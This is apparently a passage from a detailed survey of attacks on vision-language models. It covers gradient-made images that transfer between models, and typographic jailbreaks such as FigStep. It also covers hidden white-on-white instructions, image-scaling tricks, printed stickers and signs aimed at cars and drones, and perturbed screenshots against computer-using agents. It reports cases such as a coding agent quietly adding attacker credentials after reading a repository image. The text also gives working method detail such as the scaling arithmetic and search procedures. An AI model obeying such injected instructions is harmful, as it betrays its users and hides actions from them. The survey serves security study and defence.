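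Jia and colleagues' own attack succeeded an average of 75.0 percent of the time on the first six models and 66.7 percent on the five they added in August. Newer models may be a little more robust, but the drop may also reflect tuning, because Jia and colleagues chose three of the attack's settings by trying different values on the first six models and describe no such tuning on the August models. The lower average is therefore the fairer estimate for an attacker facing an unfamiliar model. Sample size also matters, since the same attack on the same six models succeeded 85.5 percent of the time on a set of only 100 pairs.

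A model's resistance to one attack is poor evidence that it will resist another. Jia and colleagues ran an earlier attack, MPCAttack, with the same surrogates and budget as their own. It succeeded on 25.0 percent of pairs against GPT-5.6 Luna. Their own attack succeeded more than twice as often, without access to Luna's weights. The gain was much smaller on Claude Opus 5, where MPCAttack already succeeded on 68.3 percent of pairs.

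There are some signs that newer models are harder to attack. Kwak and colleagues' attack succeeded 68 percent of the time on GPT-4.1 and 42 percent on GPT-5 mini, although these models also differ in size. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) compared small models from both series and also found the GPT-5 models more robust. It altered both pictures and their captions, then asked the model whether they matched.

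The attack also works outside the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the browser versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one, all three described elephants in their natural surroundings when the picture showed a pizza. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the attack works.

### What lenient scoring does to the figures

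A success rate of 50 percent sounds as if the model described the attacker's target half the time. How close the descriptions came depends on the score they had to reach. Kwak and colleagues applied four different cut-offs to the results of their own attack:

| Score needed | Llama 4 Maverick | Grok 4 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 62% | 76% | 72% | 61% |
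| Above 0.5 | 46% | 59% | 52% | 42% |
| Above 0.7 | 33% | 45% | 37% | 29% |
| Above 0.8 | 16% | 27% | 19% | 15% |

On average, 49 percent of the attacks scored above 0.5, the usual cut-off, but only 19 percent scored above 0.8. About three in five of the successes were therefore partial matches. A partial match may be enough if the attacker only wants a photograph of a dog to pass as something else, but the bottom row is more relevant if the attacker needs a particular detail in the description.

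Keyword scoring can be even more lenient. Li and colleagues introduced a rule that lists keywords for the target and counts how many appear in the description. Kwak and colleagues report three versions of it, and their attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83, 61 or 22 percent depending on the version. The most lenient version also counts some successes for attacks that barely work, probably because ordinary words turn up in many descriptions by chance. Under that version, an older attack called X-Transfer succeeded 21 percent of the time on this model, compared with 1 percent under the judge's 0.5 rule.

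The 0.5 rule doesn't seem to have this problem. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the weakest attack succeeded an average of 0.1 percent of the time across six commercial models, so the judge rarely found a match by accident. The stronger attacks' high rates therefore show that they influenced the description, though often without fully controlling it.

Some of the published numbers are also wrong. Kwak and colleagues report that Li and colleagues' attack on GPT-5 mini scored above 0.5 in 35 percent of cases but above 0.3 in only 24 percent, which is impossible because every score above 0.5 is also above 0.3.

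### Why image jailbreaks transferred so poorly

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, seem to contradict all of this. They looked for a single image that would make VLMs comply with many harmful requests, including VLMs they had not optimized it against. They used more than 40 open VLMs with different encoders and language models. They optimized each image to minimize the target-text loss, summed over many harmful requests and every model under attack. Claude 3 Opus then rated whether the replies were both harmful and useful to the person asking.

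Within 500 steps, the attack always produced an image that worked on the model under attack, but that image had little or no effect on any other model. Sharing an encoder or a language model made no difference, and neither did safety training. Schaeffer and colleagues then attacked eight VLMs at once. This took about as many steps as attacking one, and the resulting image jailbroke all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

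The only exception was near-copies of the attacked model. Schaeffer and colleagues took four VLMs that started from identical weights and shared some training data, and prepared an image on one of them. The image raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent for the attacked model. Further training of a single model also weakened the effect. An image made on a model after one pass through the training data raised the same model's score after three passes only from about 30 to 40 percent.

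With eight near-copies as surrogates, the image worked almost perfectly on most of the other near-copies. It still failed on a VLM that started with the same encoder and language model but had an extra first stage of training, which updated only the connection between them. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends heavily on how the image vectors enter the language model.

This helps explain why changed descriptions transfer better. All good encoders must place a picture of a dog near other pictures of dogs, so an attacker who pulls an image towards "dog" on several encoders is aiming at something they share. A jailbreak has no such shared target, because the attacker needs vectors that have a particular effect on a particular language model, and these may not have that effect on another model with a different connection. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits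 the results of both groups.

The attacks that transferred were the ones with a tight pixel budget, so the others can't have failed because they had too little freedom to change the image. Too much freedom may even be a disadvantage. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that there are so many more possible images than GCG text suffixes that the search can easily find one that works on all eight surrogates but on no other model. A tight budget and random crops might rule out many of these images. Schaeffer and colleagues say that more sophisticated attacks, which they didn't have the computing power to try, might have given different results.

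The two groups also set different standards for success. A description counts if it is roughly half right, whereas a jailbreak has to produce an answer that is both harmful and useful. By a weaker standard, image jailbreaks do transfer to some extent. Images that Qi and colleagues developed on one VLM also made other VLMs' replies more toxic, though Schaeffer and colleagues don't regard this as a full jailbreak. Bailey and colleagues tried attacks other than jailbreaks, using an ensemble of two VLMs, and could not show transfer. Niu and colleagues claimed in 2024 that their image jailbreaks transferred to other open VLMs, but Schaeffer and colleagues point to important differences between the two studies.

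Both main findings can therefore be true. An outsider can often make a closed VLM misdescribe a picture, and such attacks still worked on commercial models in August 2026. The evidence that image jailbreaks rarely transfer is older and comes from open models available in 2024. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they don't claim transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

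## Can words inside a picture act as instructions?

The altered images described so far rely on pixel changes that mean nothing to a person. An attacker can also write words on the picture, which requires no gradients or surrogate model because developers train VLMs to read.

### From a wrong label to an instruction

In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This is a typographic attack, in which readable text in an image changes a model's output or actions.

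CLIP picks the caption whose vector best matches the picture's, and any writing in the picture is a strong clue to the caption. People who post a photograph of a shop often name the shop, so a network that can read the sign will match more pictures correctly. If a picture of a plain apple scores 25 for "a photo of an apple" and 20 for "a photo of an iPod", the softmax makes the apple caption about 150 times as likely as the iPod caption. If an "iPod" label lowers the apple caption's score to 23 and raises the iPod caption's to 29, the iPod caption becomes about 400 times as likely, although the apple is still in full view.

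Newer models have the same weakness. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, cite a benchmark called SCAM, on which misleading text lowered models' performance by up to 42 percent.

CLIP can only match pictures with captions, so the worst a label such as "iPod" can do is cause a wrong match. In a VLM, the written words reach the language model in the same sequence as the developer's instructions and the user's question, so they can change the probability of any reply, including replies that don't repeat them. For example, an instruction on a scanned invoice to report a total of zero may change the answer to "How much do we owe?" Jain and colleagues trace the problem to instruction following, the ability that makes these models useful. Developers can't solve it by making the model ignore writing, because the model also has to read the real total from the page.

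Outsiders can use such pictures for indirect prompt injection, and users can use them for jailbreaks.

### Forbidden requests as pictures of text

The best-known jailbreak of this kind is FigStep, which Gong and colleagues introduced in 2023. The attacker takes a request that the model would refuse as typed text and sends it as a picture of the words. According to *Multimodal prompt injection*, this worked because VLMs had learned in training to refuse harmful requests as text, but not the same words in an image. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that FigStep succeeded 82.5 percent of the time across six open models.

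Their own tests at Cisco gave different results for newer models. They tried each of 1,000 harmful prompts from SALAD-Bench, a public collection, both as typed text and as black letters on a white image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The typed message sent with the image was neutral and only told the model to follow the instructions in the image. For every model except Qwen3-VL, they switched off the provider's guardrails, which are checks outside the model.

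GPT-4o judged the replies. According to a blog post by Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues, a reply counted as a success if it gave any information that could help with the harmful aim, even alongside a warning. The table shows the share of prompts that succeeded.

| How the request arrived | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
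| Image, 20-pixel letters | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Image, 10-pixel letters | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Image, 8-pixel letters | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Image, 6-pixel letters | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 20-pixel letters, turned 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| 20-pixel letters, heavily blurred | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Putting the request in an image made the attack much weaker on GPT-4o and Claude but changed little on Qwen3-VL. The old explanation, that models haven't learned to refuse requests written in images, evidently no longer fits every model.

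More than half of GPT-4o's overall drop in compliance from text to images comes from the 229 prompts, out of 1,000, that used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a computed suffix to a request. GPT-4o complied with 76.4 percent of these prompts as text and 4.9 percent as images. This is likely because a GCG suffix depends on exact tokens, and a picture of the suffix doesn't give the model those tokens. Qwen3-VL complied with about 72 percent either way, perhaps because it would have answered many of these requests without any suffix.

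Below 10 pixels, the attack's success depends mostly on whether the model can read the letters. Differences of a few points elsewhere in the table mean little, because even the plain 20-pixel images have two different results. The attack's success rate against Qwen3-VL on these images is 48.2 percent in the table, but 43.4 percent where Balakrishnan and colleagues report them again as the baseline for the distorted images.

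They also looked for a way to predict success without querying the target. An embedding model such as CLIP gives one vector for the image and one for the typed prompt. They scaled both vectors to length 1 and measured the distance *d* between them, which relates to the cosine by

*d*² = 2 − 2·cos

On one embedding model, the average distance between the image and its text was 1.265 for six-pixel letters and 1.115 for 20-pixel letters. The cosine similarities were about 0.20 and 0.38, so the larger letters were closer to the meaning of the text. Across the twelve font sizes, the success rate tended to rise as the distance fell, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 depending on the models.

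This correlation between averages shows that attacks fail when the text is hard to read, but not that the distance can pick out a dangerous image among harmless ones. An image of a harmless sentence in large print is also close to its own text.

### Pixel changes that make text readable again

If attacks succeed more often when the embeddings of an image and its text are close together, an attacker might make a failed image work by reducing the distance between them. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, tried this on images whose text was too small, blurred or rotated. They adjusted the pixels to maximise the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and its text, averaged over four embedding models, including CLIP and SigLIP. Their search method came from earlier work on transferable attacks against classifiers. They allowed pixel changes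 of up to 32/255 and ran 100 steps, which took about two and a half hours per image.

The table gives success rates before and after the change, on 50 images per row.

| Original image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel letters | 0 → 2% | 0 → 2% | 44 → 58% | 54 → 64% |
| 8-pixel letters | 0 → 10% | 0 → 8% | 88 → 82% | 68 → 64% |
| Turned 90° | 0 → 16% | 0 → 22% | 78 → 72% | 40 → 54% |
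| Blur, noise and low contrast | 0 → 8% | 0 → 14% | 86 → 74% | 76 → 64% |
| Heavy blur | 0 → 10% | 0 → 28% | 52 → 72% | 44 → 54% |

The zeros result from how Balakrishnan and Mendapara chose their prompts, which had worked on GPT-4o and Claude as text but failed on both as degraded images. A model's replies vary, so some of these prompts might have succeeded on a second try with the same image. The study reports neither a repeat run nor a test with random noise. The researchers did not use Mistral or Qwen3-VL to select prompts, and the rates on those models rose in five cases and fell in five. The gains on GPT-4o and Claude may therefore come partly from the choice of prompts.

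There is stronger evidence that the changes made text readable again. With 6-pixel letters, GPT-4o failed to read 35 of the 50 images before the change and 10 after it. Its refusals rose from 10 to 28, as it refused most of the requests it could now read. Under heavy blur, Claude gave empty replies to 39 images before the change and 14 after it, and 14 of the 50 attacks succeeded after the change.

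There is less evidence that small pixel changes also weaken refusals. For rotated text, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19 and its empty replies from 13 to 8, while 11 attacks succeeded. This is consistent with weaker refusals, but the effect is small enough that ordinary variation between runs could explain part of it. Mistral's refusals instead rose from 1 to 7 for the images with blur, noise and low contrast.

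Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels*, a blog post about this second study, makes broader claims than the paper. Cisco writes that attackers could use the method to get past optical character recognition (OCR), software that extracts text from images. But Balakrishnan and Mendapara say they did not test any detection-based defence. The post also claims that pixel patterns from a successful attack can suppress refusals in other settings, whereas the paper describes a separate search for every image and does not describe reusing patterns.

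The press report *Cisco Reveals Security Gaps in Vision Language Models* (Underhill, 2026) went further still. It lists evasion of OCR among the things the researchers demonstrated, and quotes Amy Chang of Cisco describing the changes as "tiny, imperceptible tweaks". But the limit on those changes was twice the 16/255 used in the recent transfer studies, and noise is usually easier to see on a plain white page than in a photograph. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the threat it describes.

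### Text that people overlook

An attacker who plants a picture for other people's models wants text that a model can read but people won't notice. Most people would see nothing if the letters had a pixel value of 250 on a background of 255, but the difference would still be in the file. The letters can't match the background exactly, because the pixels would then be unchanged and no model could read them.

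*AI 黑魔法（10）* (Vivian, 2026) describes an early example from October 2023. Riley Goodside put white text on a white picture, instructing the model not to describe the text but to say it didn't know and mention a sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora. The model followed these instructions.

In a 2025 *Nature Communications* study, Clusmann and colleagues printed instructions on medical images and asked VLMs to interpret the images. As Vivian explains, they used plain text in 14-point and 6-point letters, either black on white or black on a black background that imitates a radiology display. A doctor could take the dark image for an ordinary scan. All four VLMs they tested were susceptible to the instructions. The patient's scan stays intact, so a doctor who checks it can still catch the VLM's error, but one who relies on the VLM's summary may not.

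People already hide instructions in documents. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* describes a July 2026 court filing with a message to AI models in three-point white type, and the court sanctioned the plaintiff. The article also cites a May 2026 study that found hidden prompt injections in roughly 1 percent of 196,682 CVs. These are text files, not pictures, and software can extract the text whatever its colour. Vivian notes that a system may read a PDF's stored text, a picture of the page, or both, so the user often can't tell which version the model received.

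The hidden text can do more harm when the model can act. On 1 July 2026, DeepKeep (2026), a security company that sells an "AI firewall", announced an attack it calls InkJect. The attacker puts a picture with hidden instructions in a public code repository, then waits for a developer to tell an AI model to use that repository. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page on a website. The model also added a login system with administrator credentials for the attacker, without telling the developer.

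DeepKeep hid text in images either as white or nearly white lettering on white, or as lettering distorted or tilted so that OCR failed but the VLM could still read it. It tested the images on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on DeepKeep's findings, all four models carried out the hidden instructions in both versions, though they would have refused the same commands as text.

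DeepKeep's announcement says that success rates varied between models but gives no rates, so readers can't tell how reliable the attack is. DeepKeep also presents InkJect as a new class of vulnerability with little more than one academic paper about it, which is hard to reconcile with Goodside's example from 2023. DeepKeep does add delivery through a repository and a more specific consequence, a back door in working software. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the ASSET Research Group, an academic team, separately got coding agents to follow instructions in a repository image.

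*Repeat-After-Me* (2026), a paper from Meta, states that black-box prompt injection through text can succeed nearly every time, while earlier methods using images were substantially less effective at getting leading commercial models to do material harm. Such harm often requires a long, exact output, for example a command to another program with the right function name and arguments. A coding agent may be an easier target in this respect, because it already writes and runs code and can carry out a loosely worded instruction in its own way.

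### Pictures that change when a program shrinks them

An image classifier usually takes pictures of a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so a program shrinks larger ones first. Many VLM products also shrink large uploads. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues showed how an attacker can prepare a picture that turns into a different one when it is shrunk. Trail of Bits, a security company, used the same principle in 2025 to hide instructions from users of commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini. The user sees an ordinary picture, and the text appears only in the smaller copy that the model receives.

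The simplest way to shrink a picture is nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies some pixels and discards the others. If a program shrinks a 1,024 by 1,024 picture to 256 by 256 this way, it keeps one pixel from every 4 by 4 block. The other 15 have no effect on the picture the model receives.

The attacker writes the message only in the pixels that survive. To put a dark letter on a light background, the attacker might change the brightness of each surviving pixel in the letter from 200 to 40. In the small picture, the letter is then 160 steps darker than its surroundings. In the large picture, each changed pixel shares a block with 15 unchanged ones, so the block's average brightness falls by only 160/16 = 10 steps, about 4 percent of the range. If the letters cover a tenth of the small picture, the attacker must alter about 6,550 pixels, or 0.6 percent of the large one. From a normal viewing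 distance, the altered pixels may look like faint specks.

Other scaling methods make this harder. Write *S* for the shrinking program and *z* for the small picture the attacker wants. The task is to

minimise ‖δ‖₂² such that *S*(*x* + δ) ≈ *z*

This resembles the first attack on classifiers, except that the target is a whole picture instead of a wrong label. But *S* only computes weighted averages, so the attacker can solve the problem directly, without a neural network. Bilinear scaling often averages the four pixels nearest to each sampling point. In the example, the attacker would then have to change four pixels per block by 160 steps each, which darkens the block by 40 steps on average instead of 10. If the program gives all 16 pixels equal weight, the block has to darken by 160 steps on average, and the message is as visible in the large picture as in the small one.

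The attack works the same way on VLMs as on classifiers because it exploits a program that runs before either network. The hidden picture has to show another object when the target is a classifier, but it can contain a sentence when the target is a VLM.

### Cost and reliability

Writing on a picture takes far less computing than the other attacks. Computing a gradient-made image takes from under two minutes in the encoder attack by Zini and colleagues to two and a half hours in Cisco's.

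| Method | What the attacker needs | Work involved | Common reasons for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-made image | The target's weights, or surrogate encoders | Minutes to hours of computing per picture | The target differs too much from the surrogates |
| Visible or faint text | A way to get the picture to the model | A few minutes in an image editor | The model refuses, or can't read the text |
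| Image scaling | The target's scaling method and final size | Little computing, but some trials to identify the method | Another program resizes or compresses the picture first |

An image-scaling attack requires less knowledge of the model than a gradient attack but more knowledge of the product around it. *Visual Instruction Injection*, a set of online notes comparing these techniques, rates its cost and robustness as medium and warns that a screenshot or JPEG compression can change the result of the scaling and spoil the message. If the scaling works, the model receives clear text and the attack becomes ordinary prompt injection, which can still fail if the model refuses.

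Text also transfers between models more easily than pixel noise does. Any VLM that reads well enough to be useful can read the attacker's sentence, whichever encoder it has. Whether it follows that sentence depends on its training, as the gap between Mistral and GPT-4o in Cisco's tests shows. An image optimized with gradients can target a reply unrelated to any visible text, and it contains no words for a scanner to find.

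### Where text scanning fails

One defense is to extract the text from every picture with OCR and check it with the filters already used for typed text. *Multimodal prompt injection* reports that OpenAI responded to FigStep this way. A later version of FigStep splits the request across several pictures, so that no single picture contains all of it. A scanner that checks each picture separately can miss the request, but the model receives all the pieces together.

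Scanning also fails when the VLM can read words that OCR misses. Antipov explains that OCR software looks for expected letter shapes, whereas a VLM can often work out faint or distorted words from the picture as a whole. In DeepKeep's tests, tilting the text was enough to create this gap. Better OCR would narrow it, but OCR would have to improve whenever the VLM got better at reading.

In an image-scaling attack, the message becomes legible only after the image is resized, so even perfect OCR misses it in the original upload. The scanner has to check the exact copy the model receives, after all resizing and compression.

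Some instructions contain no words. NVIDIA describes attacks that use sequences of emoji-like pictures or a rebus, a puzzle in which pictures stand for words or sounds. A VLM can interpret the pictures, but OCR has no text to extract. NVIDIA therefore argues that developers should rely less on filtering a model's inputs and more on controlling its outputs.

Even when OCR extracts every word correctly, a filter still has to decide whether a sentence is an attack. "Send the form to this address" could be a normal line on a tax form or an attempt to steal the user's data, and the filter may not be able to tell which from the wording alone.

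## Do the attacks work on road signs, robots and computer screens?

An altered image file usually reaches a model nearly unchanged. A sticker on a road sign is first printed, then filmed by a moving camera in varying light. A computer-using agent sees a picture on a web page as a small part of a screenshot. Either process can make an attack fail even if it works on the original file.

### Why faint changes fail in print

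*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulties of attacking a real road sign. The camera's distance and angle to the sign change as the car approaches, as does the light. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background. Printers reproduce colours inexactly, and a change of a few steps out of 255 in a pixel's value may be too faint for the camera to record.

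Distance alone can remove most of a faint pattern. Suppose a sign is 200 pixels wide in the picture the attacker worked on, but 25 pixels wide in a picture taken from farther away. Each pixel of the smaller sign is then roughly the average of an 8 by 8 block in the original. If the attack brightened 36 pixels of a block by 8 brightness steps and darkened the other 28 by 8, the average changes by (36 − 28) × 8 / 64 = 1 step, which camera noise can easily hide.

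Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that printed adversarial images could still fool a classifier through a phone camera, but they held the phone roughly parallel to the page. Other researchers then found that small changes in viewpoint often stopped such images from working.

### Averaging over views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the changes of view into the search itself. They called the method expectation over transformation (EOT). Let *t* be one random combination of angle, distance, light and camera noise, drawn from the range *T* that the attacker expects. The classifier then receives *t*(*x*′) instead of the altered picture *x*′, and the attacker's task is to

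maximise Eₜ[ log *p*(target label | *t*(*x*′)) − λ · *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*)) ]

Eₜ is the average over all the views in *T*, *d* measures how different the altered and original pictures look, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. At each step, the program picks some random views, averages their gradients and adjusts the picture.

The logarithm makes the search favour pictures that work in every view. Suppose the classifier gives the target label probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 in three views of one picture, and 0.5 in all three views of another. The first picture has the higher average probability, 0.66, but the search selects the second because its average logarithm is higher, at −0.7 compared with −1.5.

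Making an attack work from more views makes it somewhat easier to notice. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the picture. A change that is easily large enough to work in an image file may therefore be too small to work on a poster.

The method also works on solid objects. For a given pose, each pixel in a rendered view is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface, plus a constant, so the attacker can compute gradients for the surface pattern. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle patterned to be classified as a rifle and a baseball patterned to be classified as an espresso, then photographed each 100 times from different viewpoints. Inception-v3, a CNN classifier, labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and gave it another wrong label in 16.

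### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues wanted a classifier to read a real American stop sign as "speed limit 45". They designed their alterations to work on average across real photographs of signs as well as simulated variations, because simulation can miss physical effects. They also added a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. A mask confined the alterations to areas shaped like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs.

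They tested the altered signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. For the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour on a straight road and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of pictures to which the classifier assigned the label the attacker wanted. In every row, the attacker had the classifier's weights.

| Trial | Setting | Success |
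|---|---|---|
| Flat images, random target labels | Simulation, 1,000 views of each image | 96.4% |
| Solid objects, random target labels | Simulation, 100 views of each object | 83.4% |
| Turtle as "rifle" | 3D print, 100 photographs | 82% |
| Baseball as "espresso" | 3D print, 100 photographs | 59% |
| Stop sign under a printed poster | Stationary / drive-by | 100% / 100% |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | Stationary / drive-by | 100% / 84.8% |
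| Stop sign with stickers shaped like words | Stationary | 66.7% |
| Abstract stickers, second classifier | Stationary / drive-by | 80% / 87.5% |

Some of the stop-sign successes were narrow. At 5 feet and a 45-degree angle, the sign with abstract stickers was classified as "speed limit 45" with a probability of 0.37, against 0.31 for "stop". The researchers had also cut the sign out of each picture by hand. When they used partly random crops instead, success with the abstract stickers fell to about 70 percent on the first classifier and 60 percent on the second.

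A car has to find a sign before it can classify it, and it does this with a detector, a network that locates objects in the whole frame. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection using data that the sticker researchers had shared. Eykholt's team then extended their method and fooled a detector called YOLO.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) points out that an attacker who alters objects still has to alter each one separately, and that people can see the changes. It proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead, which requires access to the camera.

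### A patch that works in any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on subtle changes. They looked for a small printed picture that would make a classifier give their chosen label wherever someone placed it. Write *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*) for the photograph *x* after a program has rotated or scaled the patch *p* according to *t* and pasted it at position *l*. The task is to

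maximise E[ log *p*(target label | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*)) ]

where the average now runs over photographs and positions as well as views. The formula has no penalty for looking unusual. Because the search averages over many backgrounds, the attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the picture.

In the best-known demonstration, the CNN VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 percent confidence. With a printed patch next to the banana, it labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. In digital tests, a patch worked far better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size. The patch transferred less well to a commercial image-recognition app, where it had some effect only when it took up a large part of the picture.

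Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier has to choose one label for a scene with several objects, so it learns to name the most prominent object. They expected a detector to report a toaster where the patch was and still recognise everything else. If they are right, the patch should also be less effective on a VLM that can mention both the banana and the toaster. But an attacker can recompute a patch to make the VLM output a particular sentence, as NVIDIA did with its traffic light.

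### Written signs for cars and drones

Some experimental vehicles use a VLM to choose their next action. DriveLM, for example, prompts a VLM with a series of questions about six camera pictures and derives a driving command from the answers. Written signs are a natural way to attack such a system. People design lettering to stay readable from different angles and distances, so a sign already has much of the robustness that an attacker would otherwise need EOT to produce.

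Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, automated the design of such signs. Their attacker can query the VLM in advance and knows its system prompt, but not its weights. The search goes as follows:

1. A language model proposes a short phrase that might produce the wanted command.
2. A program pastes the phrase into several pictures of the scene and queries the VLM. The language model gets the results and proposes another phrase, until there is a list of candidates.
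3. The program tries random combinations of phrase and colours, and scores each by how often the VLM gives the wanted answer.
4. It then draws more combinations like the best ones, and repeats.

Averaging over several pictures serves the same purpose as in EOT, but this search needs no gradients. The table shows results on pictures that Burbano and colleagues had not used in the search. The rates without a sign show how often the VLM gave the attacker's answer when there was no attack.

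| Attacker's aim | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone lands on a crowded roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM gives the wrong driving command | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| A drone follows the wrong car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes than InternVL without a sign, but the signs affected it more. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o reading text better. InternVL's driving commands were already so unreliable that the sign added only 18 percentage points to its error rate.

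The choice of words mattered more than the colours, though colours could make a large difference. In the landing task, well-chosen words in plain black and white worked on GPT-4o 25.5 percent of the time, and optimising the colours raised this to 72.8 percent. Poorly chosen words worked only 6.3 percent of the time, even with optimised colours.

Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and tested them on a small robot car. A second robot stood in the car's path, so the right command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o output a command to go ahead in 4.3 percent of cases. This rose to 87.8 percent with a sign on the other robot and 92.5 percent with a sign beside the path. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17.4 percent to 54.3 and 42.1 percent respectively with signs in the same two positions. In one reply, GPT-4o generated a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, then interpreted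 the sign to mean that it was safe. The comparison pictures contained no sign, so this test doesn't show how well an ordinary sign with the same message would have worked.

In these systems, the VLM outputs a command in words and a separate controller carries it out. Other robot policies turn images into movements more directly, such as Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), a VLM that outputs a robot arm's movements as tokens. An attacker with the weights of such a model could in principle use the target-text objective with a movement as the target. But the robot takes new pictures as it moves, so an altered object would have to keep its effect across those views.

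### Altered pictures on web pages and desktops

On a screen, no printer or camera blurs the attack, but the attacker usually controls only one picture on the page. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) studies a seller who alters their own product's photograph to make a shopper's agent, for example, misreport the product's colour or put it in the basket. The researchers built 200 such tasks on test versions of a shopping site, a classified-ads site and a forum. The perturbation budget was 16/256, and the picture took up less than 5 percent of the page's pixels.

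Many of these agents use a second, smaller model to caption the pictures on the page. If the captioner's weights are public, the attacker can compute a picture that makes it produce text of the attacker's choice, which the main model then receives. Otherwise, the attacker has to optimize the picture against several CLIP encoders and rely on the attack transferring to the agent.

| What the attacker altered | Main model | Success |
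|---|---|---|
| Picture, open captioner | GPT-4V | 67% |
| Picture, open captioner | GPT-4o | 31% |
| Picture, GPT-4o writes its own captions | GPT-4o | 19% |
| Picture, no captions | GPT-4o | 10% |
| Text of the listing | GPT-4o | 40% |

With GPT-4o as the main model, the captioner included the attacker's text in 92 percent of captions, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 31 percent of tasks. Every task started on the page with the altered picture, so these rates don't account for the chance that an agent never visits that page.

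Wu and colleagues also tested agents that check their own work. Adding a second model to judge the result lowered the attack's success rate from 31 to 25 percent when that model saw an unaltered caption. When the attack also reached the second model, the success rate rose to 36 percent, because that model sometimes rejected correct actions and recommended the attacker's goal. An extra check can therefore make an agent less safe if the check relies on the same altered picture.

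Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, attacked an agent that controlled a Windows computer by writing short pieces of code. They used projected gradient descent to find pictures that made the model write exactly the programs they wanted, which were 33 and 52 tokens long. One program used up the computer's memory and the other opened a pornographic website. The picture covered about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or in a social media post.

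Resizing and other processing complicated the search. Before shrinking each screenshot, the agent passes it through a separate program that draws numbered boxes around buttons and icons. That program has no usable gradient, so Aichberger and colleagues placed their changes where it drew no boxes. They also replaced the resizing step with an approximation that has gradients.

A picture made for one request on one screen worked every time there, but never on a new screen. Optimising over 12 requests and 12 screens together took 20,000 to 28,000 steps and produced pictures that worked every time on new requests and new screens, as long as the model always chose its most likely token. With more random sampling, they worked 75 to 90 percent of the time. They still worked fairly often after the agent had taken several steps to reach the page.

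One picture, optimised on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision at once, worked on all three at least 92 percent of the time but failed on a fourth version from the same family. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that image jailbreaks rarely transfer to new models, and it limits the attack to agents whose model the attacker has.

### Figures from the developers

Developers mostly test their agents against a broader kind of prompt injection, such as hidden text on a web page, so their figures are weak evidence of how agents handle images computed to mislead them. Anthropic has published the most detail, and it tested browser use with an automated attacker that adapted its attempts. VentureBeat reports results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which included a separate test of agents that work through a graphical screen.

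| Model and task | Attempts allowed | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment, rate per attack | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical screen | 1 | 17.8% | not reported here |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The safeguards greatly reduced the success of attacks in the browser, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time on the graphical screen. The browser figure counts individual attacks, so it can't be compared directly with the last row.

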